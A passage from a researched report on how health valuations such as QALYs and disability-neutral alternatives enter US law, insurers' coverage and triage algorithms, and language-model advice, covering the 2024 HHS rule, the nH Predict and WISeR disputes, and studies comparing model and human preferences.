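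The station example shows how hard the sorting would be. If the city could easily afford a lift, the loss is unjust and the payer should ignore it, but the payer may count the loss if the money would have to come from something more important. Persad lets each society apply its own view of justice, so two payers could reach different weights from the same evidence. Persad warns that clinicians who guessed at the causes case by case would also be open to bias.

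### American law from Oregon to drug-price negotiation

In 1992 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused to approve Oregon's plan to rank treatments for Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes. The ranking drew on a telephone survey in which members of the public rated symptoms and disabilities. HHS thought the ranking might violate the Americans with Disabilities Act, partly because of whose valuations Oregon had used. The state revised the ranking and won approval the following year.

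Section 1182 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 restricts how Medicare, which mainly insures older people, may use QALYs. According to the text that PIPC (2023) quotes in a letter to HHS, Medicare may not use a cost per QALY, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, as a threshold for coverage, payment or incentive programmes. The section does not stop private insurers from using QALYs.

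The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which lets Medicare negotiate the prices of some drugs, has a more specific rule. Officials may not use evidence in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as worth less than extending someone else's. The clause protects more groups than the earlier law but sets no rule for how officials should value an improvement in health.

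### What the 2024 regulation bars and permits

HHS extended this principle beyond Medicare in *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), a regulation under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act. That law bans disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The part on value assessment, 45 CFR 84.57, applies when all of these conditions hold, going by the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024):

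- An organisation receives money from HHS, as a state Medicaid agency does. Using a contractor's tool does not exempt it.
- It relies on some way of valuing care that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability".
- It uses the result to deny disabled people a service or give them an unequal opportunity to get it, including through the terms on which it offers the service.

The regulation therefore restricts particular uses of QALYs rather than banning them. HHS's explanation gives these answers for an organisation that the rule covers:

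| Use | Position under 84.57 |
|---|---|
| Restricting a drug because its added years count for less when patients are disabled | Barred |
| Doing so with a score that makes up the difference by rewarding better quality of life | Still barred |
| Setting a price by how much a drug improves quality of life | Permitted |
| Using QALYs in academic research | Permitted |
| Taking a price from that research | Permitted only if the method behind the price does not discount life extension |
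| Using the public's quality weights | No general ban, but other parts of the regulation may apply |

HHS also rejected the defence that a QALY figure is "only one step" in a decision. The rule applies even when the treatment is for the disabling condition itself, so an insurer that discounted the years added by a cystic fibrosis drug could not defend this by saying that only people with cystic fibrosis need the drug.

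Many commenters wanted HHS to stop payers from discounting quality of life as well. HHS declined because measures that reward improvements in quality of life often help disabled people by giving payers a reason to pay more for treatments that make them feel better. A separate section, 84.56, bars medical decisions based on a belief that a disabled person's life has less value. HHS said that Section 504 also covers discrimination through algorithms and AI.

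HHS did not endorse any particular measure. On a plain reading, evLYG and HYT both comply with section 84.57, since neither values an added year less because of disability. Compliance does not make either one a good guide to what patients want, because a payer could also comply by using a measure that ranks ten miserable years above nine good ones.

### Whether the rule still stands

Seventeen states sued in September 2024, asking a federal court in Texas to strike down the new regulations and declare Section 504 itself unconstitutional. They dropped the constitutional claim in 2025. Nine of the states continued the case, now called *Texas v. Kennedy*, with an amended complaint in January 2026 that focused on the duty to serve disabled people in the community rather than in institutions. On 31 August 2026, the Justice Department and the remaining states jointly proposed a judgment to end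 the case.

The judge signed the proposed judgment on 23 September 2026, making it final and striking down the community integration provisions nationwide, according to DREDF, the campaigning group that helped produce the National Council on Disability's report. DREDF says the order does not affect the rest of the 2024 regulation, including section 84.57.

The rule is not secure, however. The proposed judgment, which the Attorney General of Texas (2026) filed with the other parties, dismissed the states' remaining claims "without prejudice", so the states could bring them again. HHS could also amend the rule, and it told the court in 2025 that it was planning further rulemaking on Section 504. Enforcement also depends on HHS, which stopped defending the integration provisions.

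Some campaigners want Congress to ban QALYs in more federal programmes. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this in February 2024, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress without a Senate vote. Any similar bill still pending in early January 2027 will also lapse. The Alliance for Aging Research (2023) supported a wider ban but warned that banning QALYs by name would leave payers free to use other measures with the same effect.

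ICER would rather restrict how payers use QALYs. In *Cost-Effectiveness, the QALY, and the evLYG*, its model clause for state laws forbids using cost per QALY to single out groups for whom a treatment is less cost-effective because of age, severe illness or an existing disability. It also forbids placing less value on extending those patients' lives because of an existing disability or chronic condition. A state could still use QALYs to compare treatments that improve health without extending life.

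### England's different approach

England still multiplies added years of life by a quality weight based on the public's valuations. At NICE's upper threshold of £35,000 per QALY, ten more years justify spending up to £350,000 on someone in full health but only £210,000 on someone with a weight of 0.6. In 2022 NICE began multiplying the QALYs from some treatments by 1.2 or 1.7 to compensate for severity. The higher multiplier would raise the £210,000 to £357,000.

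Unlike evLYG, NICE's multiplier also increases the value of improvements in quality of life. But the multiplier depends on how much health patients lose compared with other people their age, which NICE calculates using quality weights. If first-hand weights made a condition look milder, a treatment for it could lose its multiplier. Under evLYG, added years would keep their value however patients rated their lives.

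QALYs may also influence American drug prices through the prices other countries set. In May 2025 President Trump issued an order intended to bring American drug prices closer to those in other rich countries. Copenhagen Economics' *QALY use in selected OECD countries* (2026) notes that QALYs are often an important part of how those countries set prices. If American prices follow theirs, a QALY calculation in London could affect what Medicare pays for a drug, even though the law limits Medicare's own use of QALYs.

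### Where the choice of valuation still matters

The opening example gave life with paraplegia a weight of 0.6 from the man imagining it and 0.9 from the woman living with it. This is how each measure would count ten years:

| | QALYs: his weight or hers | evLYG: his weight or hers | HYT: his weight or hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more years with paraplegia for someone who would otherwise die now | 6 or 9 | 8.51 either way | 10 either way |
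| A cure for someone who would live ten years anyway | 4 or 1 | 4 or 1 | 4 or 1 |
| Ten more years and a cure for someone who would otherwise die now | 10 either way | 8.51 either way | 14 or 11 |

Ten more years with paraplegia count for slightly less under ICER's version of evLYG than they would in QALYs that use the woman's weight. Disabled people who rate their lives above 0.851 would therefore do better with QALYs based on their own ratings, if payers accepted those ratings.

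Equal-value measures also change what people with paraplegia can gain from first-hand weights. If a payer uses evLYG or HYT, the woman's rating no longer helps her get life-saving treatment but still reduces the value of a cure from 4 to 1. A commenter on the 2024 regulation warned HHS that relying only on patients' preferences could undervalue treatments, and HHS agreed that it should not require payers to use those preferences.

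First-hand weights can also raise the value of improving health, because that value depends on the difference between the weights before and after treatment. Suppose a drug relieves nerve pain in people with paraplegia. Members of the public, who think paraplegia is terrible with or without pain, might say the drug raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.6, while people with paraplegia might say it raises the weight from 0.6 to 0.9. Under all three measures, ten years of relief for someone who would live that long anyway would count for 1 using the public's weights and 3 using first-hand ones.

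## Where valuations enter AI triage and coverage tools

When pain relief counts for 1 QALY or 3 depending on who was asked, someone can at least see the difference by checking the calculation. Much of the software that hospitals and insurers use contains no such calculation. Judgments about how good life is with a disability can still affect its results through the coverage rules, the training data or the outcome that the developers chose to predict.

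### Five routes into software

Valuations are easiest to find in a tool when they are explicit quality weights. In medical decision analysis, software multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility and recommends the option with the highest total. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, note that asking every patient for utilities takes too long, so analysts commonly use averages from population surveys. Suppose a tool compares medicine that leaves every patient with a utility of 0.98 with an operation that restores 90% of patients to full health and leaves 10% with a colostomy. If the tool uses the weight of 0.85 from current colostomy patients, the operation scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.985 and the tool recommends it. If it uses the 0.70 from former patients, the operation scores 0.97 and the tool recommends the medicine. An auditor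 can find out who supplied the weight, substitute another group's, and see which recommendations change.

Coverage criteria can reflect the same weight without stating it. An insurer might limit a Duchenne drug to boys who can still walk because a cost-effectiveness model gave boys who cannot walk a weight of 0.21. The software would check only whether a boy can walk, so an auditor reading the code would see an ordinary clinical rule. To find the valuation, the auditor would have to trace each criterion to the study or committee paper that justified it. The federal rule against discounting disabled people's added years, 45 CFR 84.57, can apply here too.

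A model trained on past decisions reproduces the valuations of the people who made them, such as doctors and insurance reviewers. If reviewers approved 80% of rehabilitation requests from nondisabled patients and 60% from wheelchair users with the same clinical need, a model that predicts their decisions perfectly will keep the 20-point gap and look accurate in testing. Deleting the word "wheelchair" from the records may not remove the gap, because prescriptions and previous admissions can also reveal wheelchair use. An auditor can submit pairs of records that differ only in a long-standing disability and compare the results, provided the disability doesn't change how much the treatment would help.

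Developers also choose proxies, measurable outcomes that stand in for what they care about. A 2019 study in *Science* by Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm meant to identify patients with high health needs predicted their costs instead. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Length of stay and speed of recovery could similarly disadvantage disabled people. A woman with paraplegia who breaks an arm can no longer push her wheelchair or move herself into bed, so she may need weeks more rehabilitation than other people with the same fracture. A tool that compares her only with people of her age and diagnosis will predict too short a stay.

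In that example, the valuation comes from whoever decided that a short stay was a good result, not from survey respondents rating anyone's life. An auditor can test it by comparing the proxy with something that matters to patients, such as whether they can manage at home. DREDF's *Disability Bias in Clinical Algorithms* (2023) gives another example, NarxCare, a commercial tool that scores patients' risk of opioid addiction. One factor is visits to several healthcare providers, which many people with complex disabilities need.

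The values behind free-text advice are the hardest to trace. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, the case of a short 14-year-old boy who might receive growth hormone, and instructed it to take the view of the treating doctor, the insurer or the boy's parents. The medical facts stayed the same, so any difference in the advice came from the instruction. Other values come from the training text and from the people who rate a model's answers during training. About 40 contractors did this for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. An auditor therefore needs both the model and the hidden instructions that a hospital or insurer gives it, and has to repeat each case in several wordings. Researchers have begun to measure the preferences in such models' answers when the instructions don't specify whose view to take.

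### Triage scores in the pandemic

The best-documented precedent for ranking patients by score comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when American states and other governments drafted rules for allocating ventilators and intensive care beds. Most of these rules used simple clinical scores, not AI, but they raised the same question a triage model would, which is whether a prediction of survival can treat disabled people unfairly even when it gives no weight to quality of life.

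Many protocols used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives a patient 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, with more points for worse function. The points for the brain come from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors designed to assess acute brain injury by scoring eye opening, speech and movement. A man with cerebral palsy who is fully alert and can move on request, but never speaks, loses four of the coma scale's 15 points. The resulting 11 adds two points to his SOFA score, which he would not get if he talked normally. Those two points reflect a lifelong disability and don't help predict whether he will survive pneumonia.

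*An ethical analysis of clinical triage protocols and decision-making frameworks* (Zhu, Brenna and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem and a related one with the Clinical Frailty Score, which rates people as frailer if they have trouble moving around or need help with washing and dressing. Needing such help may be a sign of failing health in an older person, but may only reflect the injury in a 30-year-old with a stable spinal cord injury. Ontario's draft protocol of 2020 excluded patients with a predicted mortality above 80%, and its criteria included severe cognitive impairment, advanced neurodegenerative disease and poor frailty scores.

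Disability organisations objected to quality-of-life judgments, blanket exclusions and the use of long-term survival as a criterion. Some of their complaints led to changes. Pennsylvania removed language that singled out particular disabilities and added individual assessments, and the civil rights office at HHS then closed a complaint against the state as resolved. The revised guidelines still took account of patients' chances of survival and the years of life treatment might save.

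Persad (2020), in *Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic*, defends that result. He rejects quality-of-life judgments in triage because they are likely to include unjust biases, and he thinks patients' own views of their quality of life deserve deference. Patients have no similar expertise about how long they will live, he argues, and doctors can check survival predictions against earlier patients' outcomes. He would therefore let hospitals consider patients' chance of survival, how much of a scarce treatment they will need and, with less priority, the years of life gained. For years gained, he prefers short-term predictions, partly because long-term ones are more likely to reflect poverty and other injustice.

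Persad's main example has 20 ventilators and 40 patients, half with a 50% chance of survival if treated and half with a 10% chance. Giving the ventilators to the first group saves ten people. A lottery would give each group ten ventilators on average and save six people, five from the first group and one from the second. Persad argues that choosing by chance of survival would probably save more disabled people too, because most disabilities do not affect the chance of surviving COVID-19 and many disabled people were at high risk of catching it.

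He tests this with an assumption that favours the lottery, in which everyone in the 10% group is disabled but only five people in the 50% group are. Choosing by survival then saves 2.5 disabled people on average, and the lottery saves 2.25. With four disabled people in the 50% group, the two methods save equal numbers, and with three, the lottery saves more (1.75 against 1.5). So the claim about disabled people as a whole depends on figures that a hospital may not have. Under either assumption, choosing by survival also reduces the 10% group's chance of a ventilator from one-half to zero.

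Persad reports the law professor Samuel Bagenstos's view that it is unfair to make disabled people suffer for a shortage that governments caused by investing too little. One version of the disability-rights position allows a hospital to consider a disability only if the patient would soon die of it even if treated. Persad answers that a lottery also leaves disabled people to die, though nobody knows beforehand who they will be. He adds that if hospitals ignore patients' chances of survival, someone with cystic fibrosis who was likely to recover could die because the ventilator went to someone with the same disease who was not.

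Zhu and colleagues object to the goal of maximising benefit itself. They want triage to reflect a broader idea of justice, based on the capabilities that Nussbaum thinks everyone is owed, and they want disabled people to help write the rules. Ontario's draft was guiding hospitals before a news report brought it to public attention. But Zhu and colleagues do not say which of two patients should get the last ventilator, which hospitals need to know.

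Persad's argument is persuasive where the difference in survival is large and the prediction is accurate. The case of the man with cerebral palsy shows how a prediction can be inaccurate. Comparing him with his own usual state, or leaving out the speech item, would correct the error. Developers can check for such errors by comparing predicted with actual deaths separately for disabled and nondisabled patients. If 40% of nondisabled patients with a certain score die but only 20% of those with stable disabilities do, the score overstates the second group's risk. DREDF adds that some disabled people need longer to respond to treatment, so a rule that withdraws ventilators after a fixed number of days could withdraw theirs too soon, even if the first prediction was right.

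### nH Predict

Coverage software affects far more people than pandemic triage did. The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth owns. naviHealth works for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare benefits. It reviews stays in skilled nursing facilities, where many people go for rehabilitation after hospital. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation for Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, and then stopped paying. His family paid for almost a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in November 2023.

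According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), nH Predict estimates how much function a patient will regain, how long the stay will be, how much therapy and home support the patient will need, and where similar patients went afterwards. Care coordinators use it to help schedule reviews. The company says that coordinators can approve care but only physicians can refuse it, and that physicians do not rely on the tool when they do. The plaintiffs say the tool replaced the physicians' judgment.

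Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports two pieces of evidence that support the plaintiffs. naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is accurate, the prediction could influence care even though a physician signed every refusal. A Senate investigation also found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The company introduced new reviewers and procedures along with the tool, so the increase does not show how much the tool contributed.

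The "90% error rate" that circulates online is much weaker evidence. It comes from the plaintiffs' claim that about 90% of refusals were reversed on appeal, but the plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. That is about two in every 1,000 refusals, and nobody knows how many of the other 998 were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on the tool's design, its goals and whether the company meant it to replace physicians. But UnitedHealth can withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the tool, which an auditor would need to look for a hidden valuation.

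In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* by the magistrate judge, Elkins (2026), gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may have moved, because on 1 September, according to a docket entry by Elkins (2026), the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer, extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose new dates for later steps. The remaining dispute is over breach of contract, because the plan documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so a win for the plaintiffs would not establish that the tool undervalued disabled people's lives.

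### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, seldom required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, that requires approval for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI, which assesses whether the treatment is clinically appropriate and meets Medicare's coverage rules (Yaver, 2026, *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*).

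The contractors' pay adds another valuation. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that contractors receive a percentage of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim. Suppose the share is 10% and a device to relieve nerve pain costs $20,000. The contractor earns $2,000 if Medicare does not pay for the device and nothing if it does, however much pain the patient is in. Electrical nerve stimulators and steroid injections into the spine are both on the list, so many of the patients affected are seeking pain relief rather than a longer life. CMS limits the incentive by requiring a clinician to review every refusal, withholding the contractor's payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and reducing pay for poor quality scores.

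The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for records of the pilot. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes about 1,000 pages that include complaints from providers and reports of delays, refusals and harm to patients. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, released over 800 more pages in October. In letters from the first three months, CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, though the limit was three. CMS also questioned the pattern of refusals in Washington. Hospitals there said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that they had once completed in about two weeks.

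Hanson points out that the letters do not show whether anyone lost care they needed. Most of the problems CMS described were backlogs, missing letters and a late website, which could happen without any AI. According to the summary in The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026), CMS replied to EFF that clinicians decide when to recommend non-payment and that the pilot leaves Medicare's coverage policy unchanged.

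Congress has not stopped the WISeR pilot. Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that a Senate attempt to end it failed along party lines in July. A House committee approved a spending bill that would have defunded it, but the bill stalled. Congress instead passed a temporary funding law that left the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill is another chance to halt the pilot. CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031.

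### Cigna's PxDx, and which tools contain a quality weight

A lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, alleges that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second, according to Potter's summary of the complaint. Cigna was still fighting the case in September 2026. If the allegation is true, a doctor formally made each decision but cannot have considered what the treatment meant to the patient.

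None of the public descriptions of these tools mentions a quality weight, although they leave a good deal unknown:

| Tool | What it does, as described | Does it contain a quality weight? |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA, as used in triage | Scores organ function to predict short-term survival | No, the scoring rules are public |
| nH Predict | Predicts recovery, length of stay and care needs | None described, but the rules and code are undisclosed |
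| WISeR contractors' AI | Checks requests against coverage rules and clinical appropriateness | None described; unknown for each company's model |
| PxDx | Allegedly lets doctors refuse claims in batches | Unknown |

AAHD's *The AI Boom in Healthcare*, a 2026 article from an American disability health organisation, warns that AI could automate decisions based on QALYs and so spread their use. It names no insurer or tool that does this, so the warning is a forecast, though a plausible one, because a developer could copy a published value set into software in an afternoon. For the tools in the table, the more immediate concern is a prediction based on patients who recover differently, or a payment scheme that rewards refusal, and a ban on QALYs would affect neither.

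### Rules aimed at health algorithms

The federal rule that deals most directly with such tools is 45 CFR 92.210, which HHS issued in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It forbids health organisations that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper flowcharts as well as AI. Since 1 May 2025, these organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure disability, race, colour, national origin, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

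A length-of-stay model may have no input labelled "disability" but still use a score for walking or washing, which is arguably a measure of disability. An organisation that searched only for the label would miss the model. The rule also does not specify whose valuation a tool should use. A hospital could comply using weights from either the public or people who have the condition, as long as the result did not discriminate.

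California, Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have passed laws restricting the use of AI in insurers' refusals. California's SB 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. An AI tool used in the review must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and cannot rely solely on data about a group. For the woman with paraplegia and a broken arm, an average for people with her fracture would not be enough. State and federal rules on AI change often, so an organisation should check the current text before relying on any of them.

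State laws like these probably do little for the patients in the nH Predict case. The court dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because the Medicare Act overrides much state law on Medicare Advantage plans. WISeR is a federal programme, so a state would have trouble regulating it too.

Human review protects patients only if reviewers have the freedom and time to disagree. DREDF warns that people tend to defer to a computer's recommendation even when it conflicts with their own expertise, and cites pilots and intensive care doctors as examples. An auditor could measure how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the tool. But frequent agreement could mean that the tool is good, so a better test is to include some cases with recommendations known to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch.

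Appeals catch some errors, but most patients who are refused care never appeal. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage plans refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, a figure that includes refusals made with and without AI. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals, leaving about 2.8 million refusals unchallenged. DREDF wants every refusal notice to state in plain language that an algorithm was involved and to offer an appeal that examines how it was used. A patient whose predicted recovery was based on people without her disability would then at least know what to challenge.

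## Whose valuations language models reproduce

When a language model gives advice about a patient with paraplegia, there may be no quality weight to trace. Researchers then have to infer whose view the advice resembles by putting the same questions to the model and to people and comparing the answers. What the comparison shows depends on whether those people have paraplegia themselves or are only imagining life with it.

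### Choosing between life stories

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model, and a broad sample of Americans to choose between completed lives. The study used 28 stories, most of them three to five paragraphs long, about fictional people's work, families, hobbies and deaths, and varied the details at random. The person in the story died between the ages of 60 and 90 and earned up to a third more or less than a typical income for the job. Some versions added a sentence about hardship at work or about good health before the final illness.

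Readers saw two stories at a time and answered "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to match the US adult population. GPT-5.4 received the same pairs and an instruction to answer as an adult American. Nobody had yet published the survey's results, so the model could not have learned them from its training text.

| | Another person | GPT-5.4, answering at once | GPT-5.4, reasoning first |
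|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with its or their own choice when asked again | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Highest possible correlation with a person's choice, if it always identified the majority preference | – | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Estimated share of pairs in which it identified the majority preference | – | 86% | 92% |

A correlation of 0.22 means that two people who saw the same pair chose the same story 61% of the time. GPT-5.4's choice matched a person's about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first. Its choice therefore predicts a person's choice better than another person's does.

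Part of this advantage comes from consistency. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later repeated their choice only 74% of the time, and the researchers estimate that people answer as if at random in about 30% of cases. With that noise removed, an average of 80% of people prefer the same story in a pair. Even a model that always picked the majority's favourite would disagree with the minority and with some of the random answers, so its correlation with individual people could not exceed 0.38 or 0.39. Dividing the actual correlations by these ceilings gives the 86% and 92%. Both estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points, so the lower one is compatible with a range of about 63% to 100%.

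GPT-5.4 also valued whole stories much as people did. The researchers calculated how much income each story's fixed content, such as relationships and career, was worth to people and to the model. People's valuations accounted for 84% of the variation in the model's valuations when it answered immediately and 58% when it reasoned first.

### Why this is agreement with people who imagine

The respondents had not lived the lives in the stories. They imagined both lives from a few paragraphs and typically spent a little over two minutes on each choice. The study is good evidence that GPT-5.4 can approximate what the American public says about imagined lives. Most national value sets also begin with the public's judgments of imagined lives. If people misjudge such lives, as healthy people misjudged life on dialysis, a model that matches them perfectly will repeat the mistake. Abdel Haq and colleagues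 acknowledge that they cannot yet tell whether models recover people's preferences or copy biases that look like preferences.

The same respondents rated how well the statement "I would rather die than live with debilitating pain" described them, averaging 6.8 out of 10. Some of them may live with such pain, but most were probably imagining it. A tool that matched this group's preferences could assign very low weights to health states that people living in them rate much higher.

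The "good health" sentence does not fill this gap, because it contains little information about disability. In one story it describes a musician who was "seldom ill", and in another a couple who keep fit by mountain biking. Stories without the sentence don't describe the person as ill or disabled, so the comparison is only between stories that mention good health and stories that don't. It doesn't provide a quality weight for paraplegia or depression.

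GPT-5.4's choices favoured the life with good health. The sentence affected the model's choices 3.6 to 4.7 times as much as people's, but this ratio is weak evidence that the model gives health far more weight than the public does, because the effect on people was too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The study's results for length of life and hardship at work are more informative. Relative to income, a longer life carried about 45% more weight in GPT-5.4's answers than in people's when the model answered at once, and more than twice as much when it reasoned first. Like a time trade-off, the effect of hardship divided by the effect of longevity roughly indicates how much life a person would give up to avoid the hardship. When GPT-5.4 answered at once, its answers implied giving up about half as much life as people's did, and when it reasoned first, about three quarters as much.

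Hardship at work is not a health state, and the estimates are imprecise. But if the same pattern held for illness, the model would give up fewer years of life than the public would to escape a condition, and so would produce a higher quality weight. That weight could look like a first-hand valuation even though it came only from a strong preference for long lives.

In further runs, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added their answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, risk, pain and long life. Neither version matched people's preferences meaningfully better. The researchers did not test a prompt to answer as someone with a disability, but this result is a reason to doubt that such a prompt would be enough.

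### Predicting how satisfied people are

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' predictions of life satisfaction with people's own ratings, using survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models predicted each person's rating from facts such as income, health, education and country. Their predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary statistical regression.

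The survey found that people in poor health were less satisfied with their lives, but the models overestimated the difference, as they did for unemployment. Healthy people err in the same direction about dialysis, lung disease and diabetes, so these models seem to have learned an outsider's view of poor health from their training text.

This is the closest published comparison with first-hand reports, but it is not a direct test of quality weights. The models were small, and newer systems have long since surpassed them. Respondents rated their own health, from very good downwards, and someone in low spirits may rate both her health and her life poorly. The survey also doesn't distinguish a woman with long-standing paraplegia, who may call her health good, from a man with a recent cancer diagnosis.

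The models' predictions clustered too close to the middle, so their largest errors were for the least satisfied people. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion but Largely Preserve Its Socioeconomic Structure* (2026) reports the same tendency, so the problem probably persisted after the 2025 models. A health service that relied on such predictions could overlook people whose condition makes life much worse than average, such as those with severe depression.

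Giving models research findings from countries that the training text covers poorly improved their predictions, but a large gap remained. The recordings of arthritis patients also only partly shifted the public's values for severe disease. Nobody seems to have given models first-hand accounts of a condition and measured how much their predictions of satisfaction change.

### How models write about disability

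A developer might hope to get a first-hand valuation by asking a model to write as a disabled person. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) asked three older models to imagine being a person with a disability, autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression and to write a social media post. They compared each model's 360 posts with posts that disabled people had written on Reddit.

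The models' posts were often too positive and left out difficulties that the real writers described. People who post on Reddit about their disabilities may be having a harder time than other disabled people, so their posts are not a fair sample. But sampling cannot explain why a model would describe depression cheerfully. The models also linked careers and entertainment more often with nondisabled people, so their cheerful posts still gave an incomplete picture of disabled people's lives.

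The result seems to reverse when the format changes. In *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling*, Bombieri and Rospocher had models answer survey questions as 200 imaginary US residents. They report that when the prompt gave the resident a disability, the answers shifted towards stereotypes of less education, lower income and lower life satisfaction. So models can produce an uplifting post and a low satisfaction score for the same kind of person. Neither is testimony, and if a developer used one of them as "the patient's view", the choice of format would determine the answer.

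Another stereotype appears in the stories that models write. Researchers from Special Olympics International and Oregon State University asked five popular models for stories about people with and without intellectual disabilities. The models consistently portrayed those with intellectual disabilities as dependent, childlike and in need of supervision, according to Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate* (2026). A model that reproduces this stereotype might recommend a care home for someone who could live in a flat with support.

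Benchmarks of disability bias measure the quality of answers. *AccessEval* (2025) compares responses to ordinary questions with responses to versions that mention a disability. Mentioning a disability led to a more negative tone and more stereotypes, factual errors and refusals. One model, for example, recommended captions to someone with a visual impairment. A model could score well on such a benchmark and still treat a year of life with blindness as worth half a year with sight.

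### One answer where physicians disagree

Doctors also use language models for advice on individual patients, where the relevant comparison is with other doctors. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, built an instrument called VALUEPRISM from 50 clinical dilemmas. Each has two medically reasonable options that favour different values, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or discharging him. Twenty-five US physicians chose an option in every case, and 12 models did so ten times per case.

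In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and the models were no less consistent where physicians were more divided. Rewording the cases changed few of the models' answers, while reversing the values at stake changed 23%, so their consistency was not simply a reaction to particular phrases.

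To find the priorities behind the choices, the researchers recorded whether each option promotes (+1), leaves alone (0) or violates (−1) four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice. They then fitted the equation

log-odds of choosing option 1 = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

where each Δ is the difference between the two options on one principle and each w is the weight the choices imply. If a model keeps choosing options that override patients' wishes in order to protect them, its weight for autonomy will be low.

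Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range found among the physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy 6% to 13% of the total weight, while the physicians as a group gave it 44%. A model's ranking of the four principles is less reliable than its distance from the physicians, because the top principle changed for half the models when other physicians relabelled the options. The physicians were volunteers, mainly from academic hospitals, so they may not represent American doctors.

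VALUEPRISM doesn't measure quality weights, but a low weight for autonomy affects whose valuation counts. Suppose a woman with severe lung disease wants intensive treatment because she thinks her life is well worth living. A model that gives little weight to autonomy is more likely to override her judgment, even if it has no general quality weight for life with lung disease.

The models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, but that variety does not help a patient whose hospital uses only one model. If physicians split 60–40 on a dilemma and 1,000 patients each saw a different physician, about 600 would hear one recommendation and 400 the other. If a single model advised all 1,000, nearly all would probably hear the same recommendation.

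One argument for such uniformity is that patients with the same condition and the same wishes should get the same advice, whichever doctor is on duty. National value sets also deliberately apply one set of values to everyone. But an agency publishes its value set and can explain where the figures came from, whereas a hospital may adopt a model's priorities without knowing what they are. Asking the same model for a second opinion would not reveal them. The models' written explanations usually discussed values on both sides before settling on an answer, so a doctor reading one could easily think the recommendation was less predetermined than it was.

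### When the patient states her preferences

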